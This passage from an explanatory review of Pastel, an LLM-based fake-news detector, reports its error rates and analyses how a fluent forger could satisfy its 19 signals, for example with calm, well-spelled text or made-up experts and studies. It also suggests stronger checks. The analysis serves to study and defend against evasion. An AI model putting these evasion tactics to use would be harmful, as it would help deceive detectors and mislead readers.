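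The comparison with the direct question is less informative today because Llama 2 is obsolete. A current model would probably answer the direct question far better, but it might also answer the 19 questions better, so the size of Pastel's advantage with a newer model is hard to predict.

### Which signals a forger could satisfy

Pastel missed an average of 32.8% of false articles and wrongly flagged 10.8% of true ones. The false articles it caught triggered an average of 7.57 of the 19 signals, while those it missed triggered only 0.91. Some difference is inevitable because Pastel bases its verdicts on the signals. But many false articles had almost none of the listed weaknesses, even though nobody had written them to deceive Pastel.

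A fluent writer of false news could probably satisfy most of the signals. Several concern presentation, including spelling, tone, insults and emotional language, and a language model can easily write a calm, correctly spelled article. Others concern evidence and expert sources, but Pastel checks only whether an article appears to contain them, so a made-up study or expert could pass. Leite and colleagues warn that malicious writers could use knowledge of the signals to avoid detection.

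Combining many signals gives limited protection against this. Removing any one signal lowered Pastel's average score by at most 1.1%, so a forger would gain little by correcting one weakness. But writing well corrects many weaknesses at once, and Leite and colleagues didn't test Pastel on articles rewritten to do that.

The signal for whether reputable outlets had reported the same story is harder to satisfy honestly, because it depends on facts outside the article. It flagged 78% of the false articles that Pastel caught and 38% of those it missed, the highest share of missed articles for any signal. But Pastel didn't search for other reports, so Llama 2 had to judge from the article and what it had learned in training, which can't cover later events.

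A system that opened the cited documents and searched for other coverage would be harder to deceive. A forger would then need real documents that support the claim, or apparently reputable outlets that repeat it. The Pravda network shows that someone with enough money can set up many such outlets, so the system would also have to check whether the outlets were independent.
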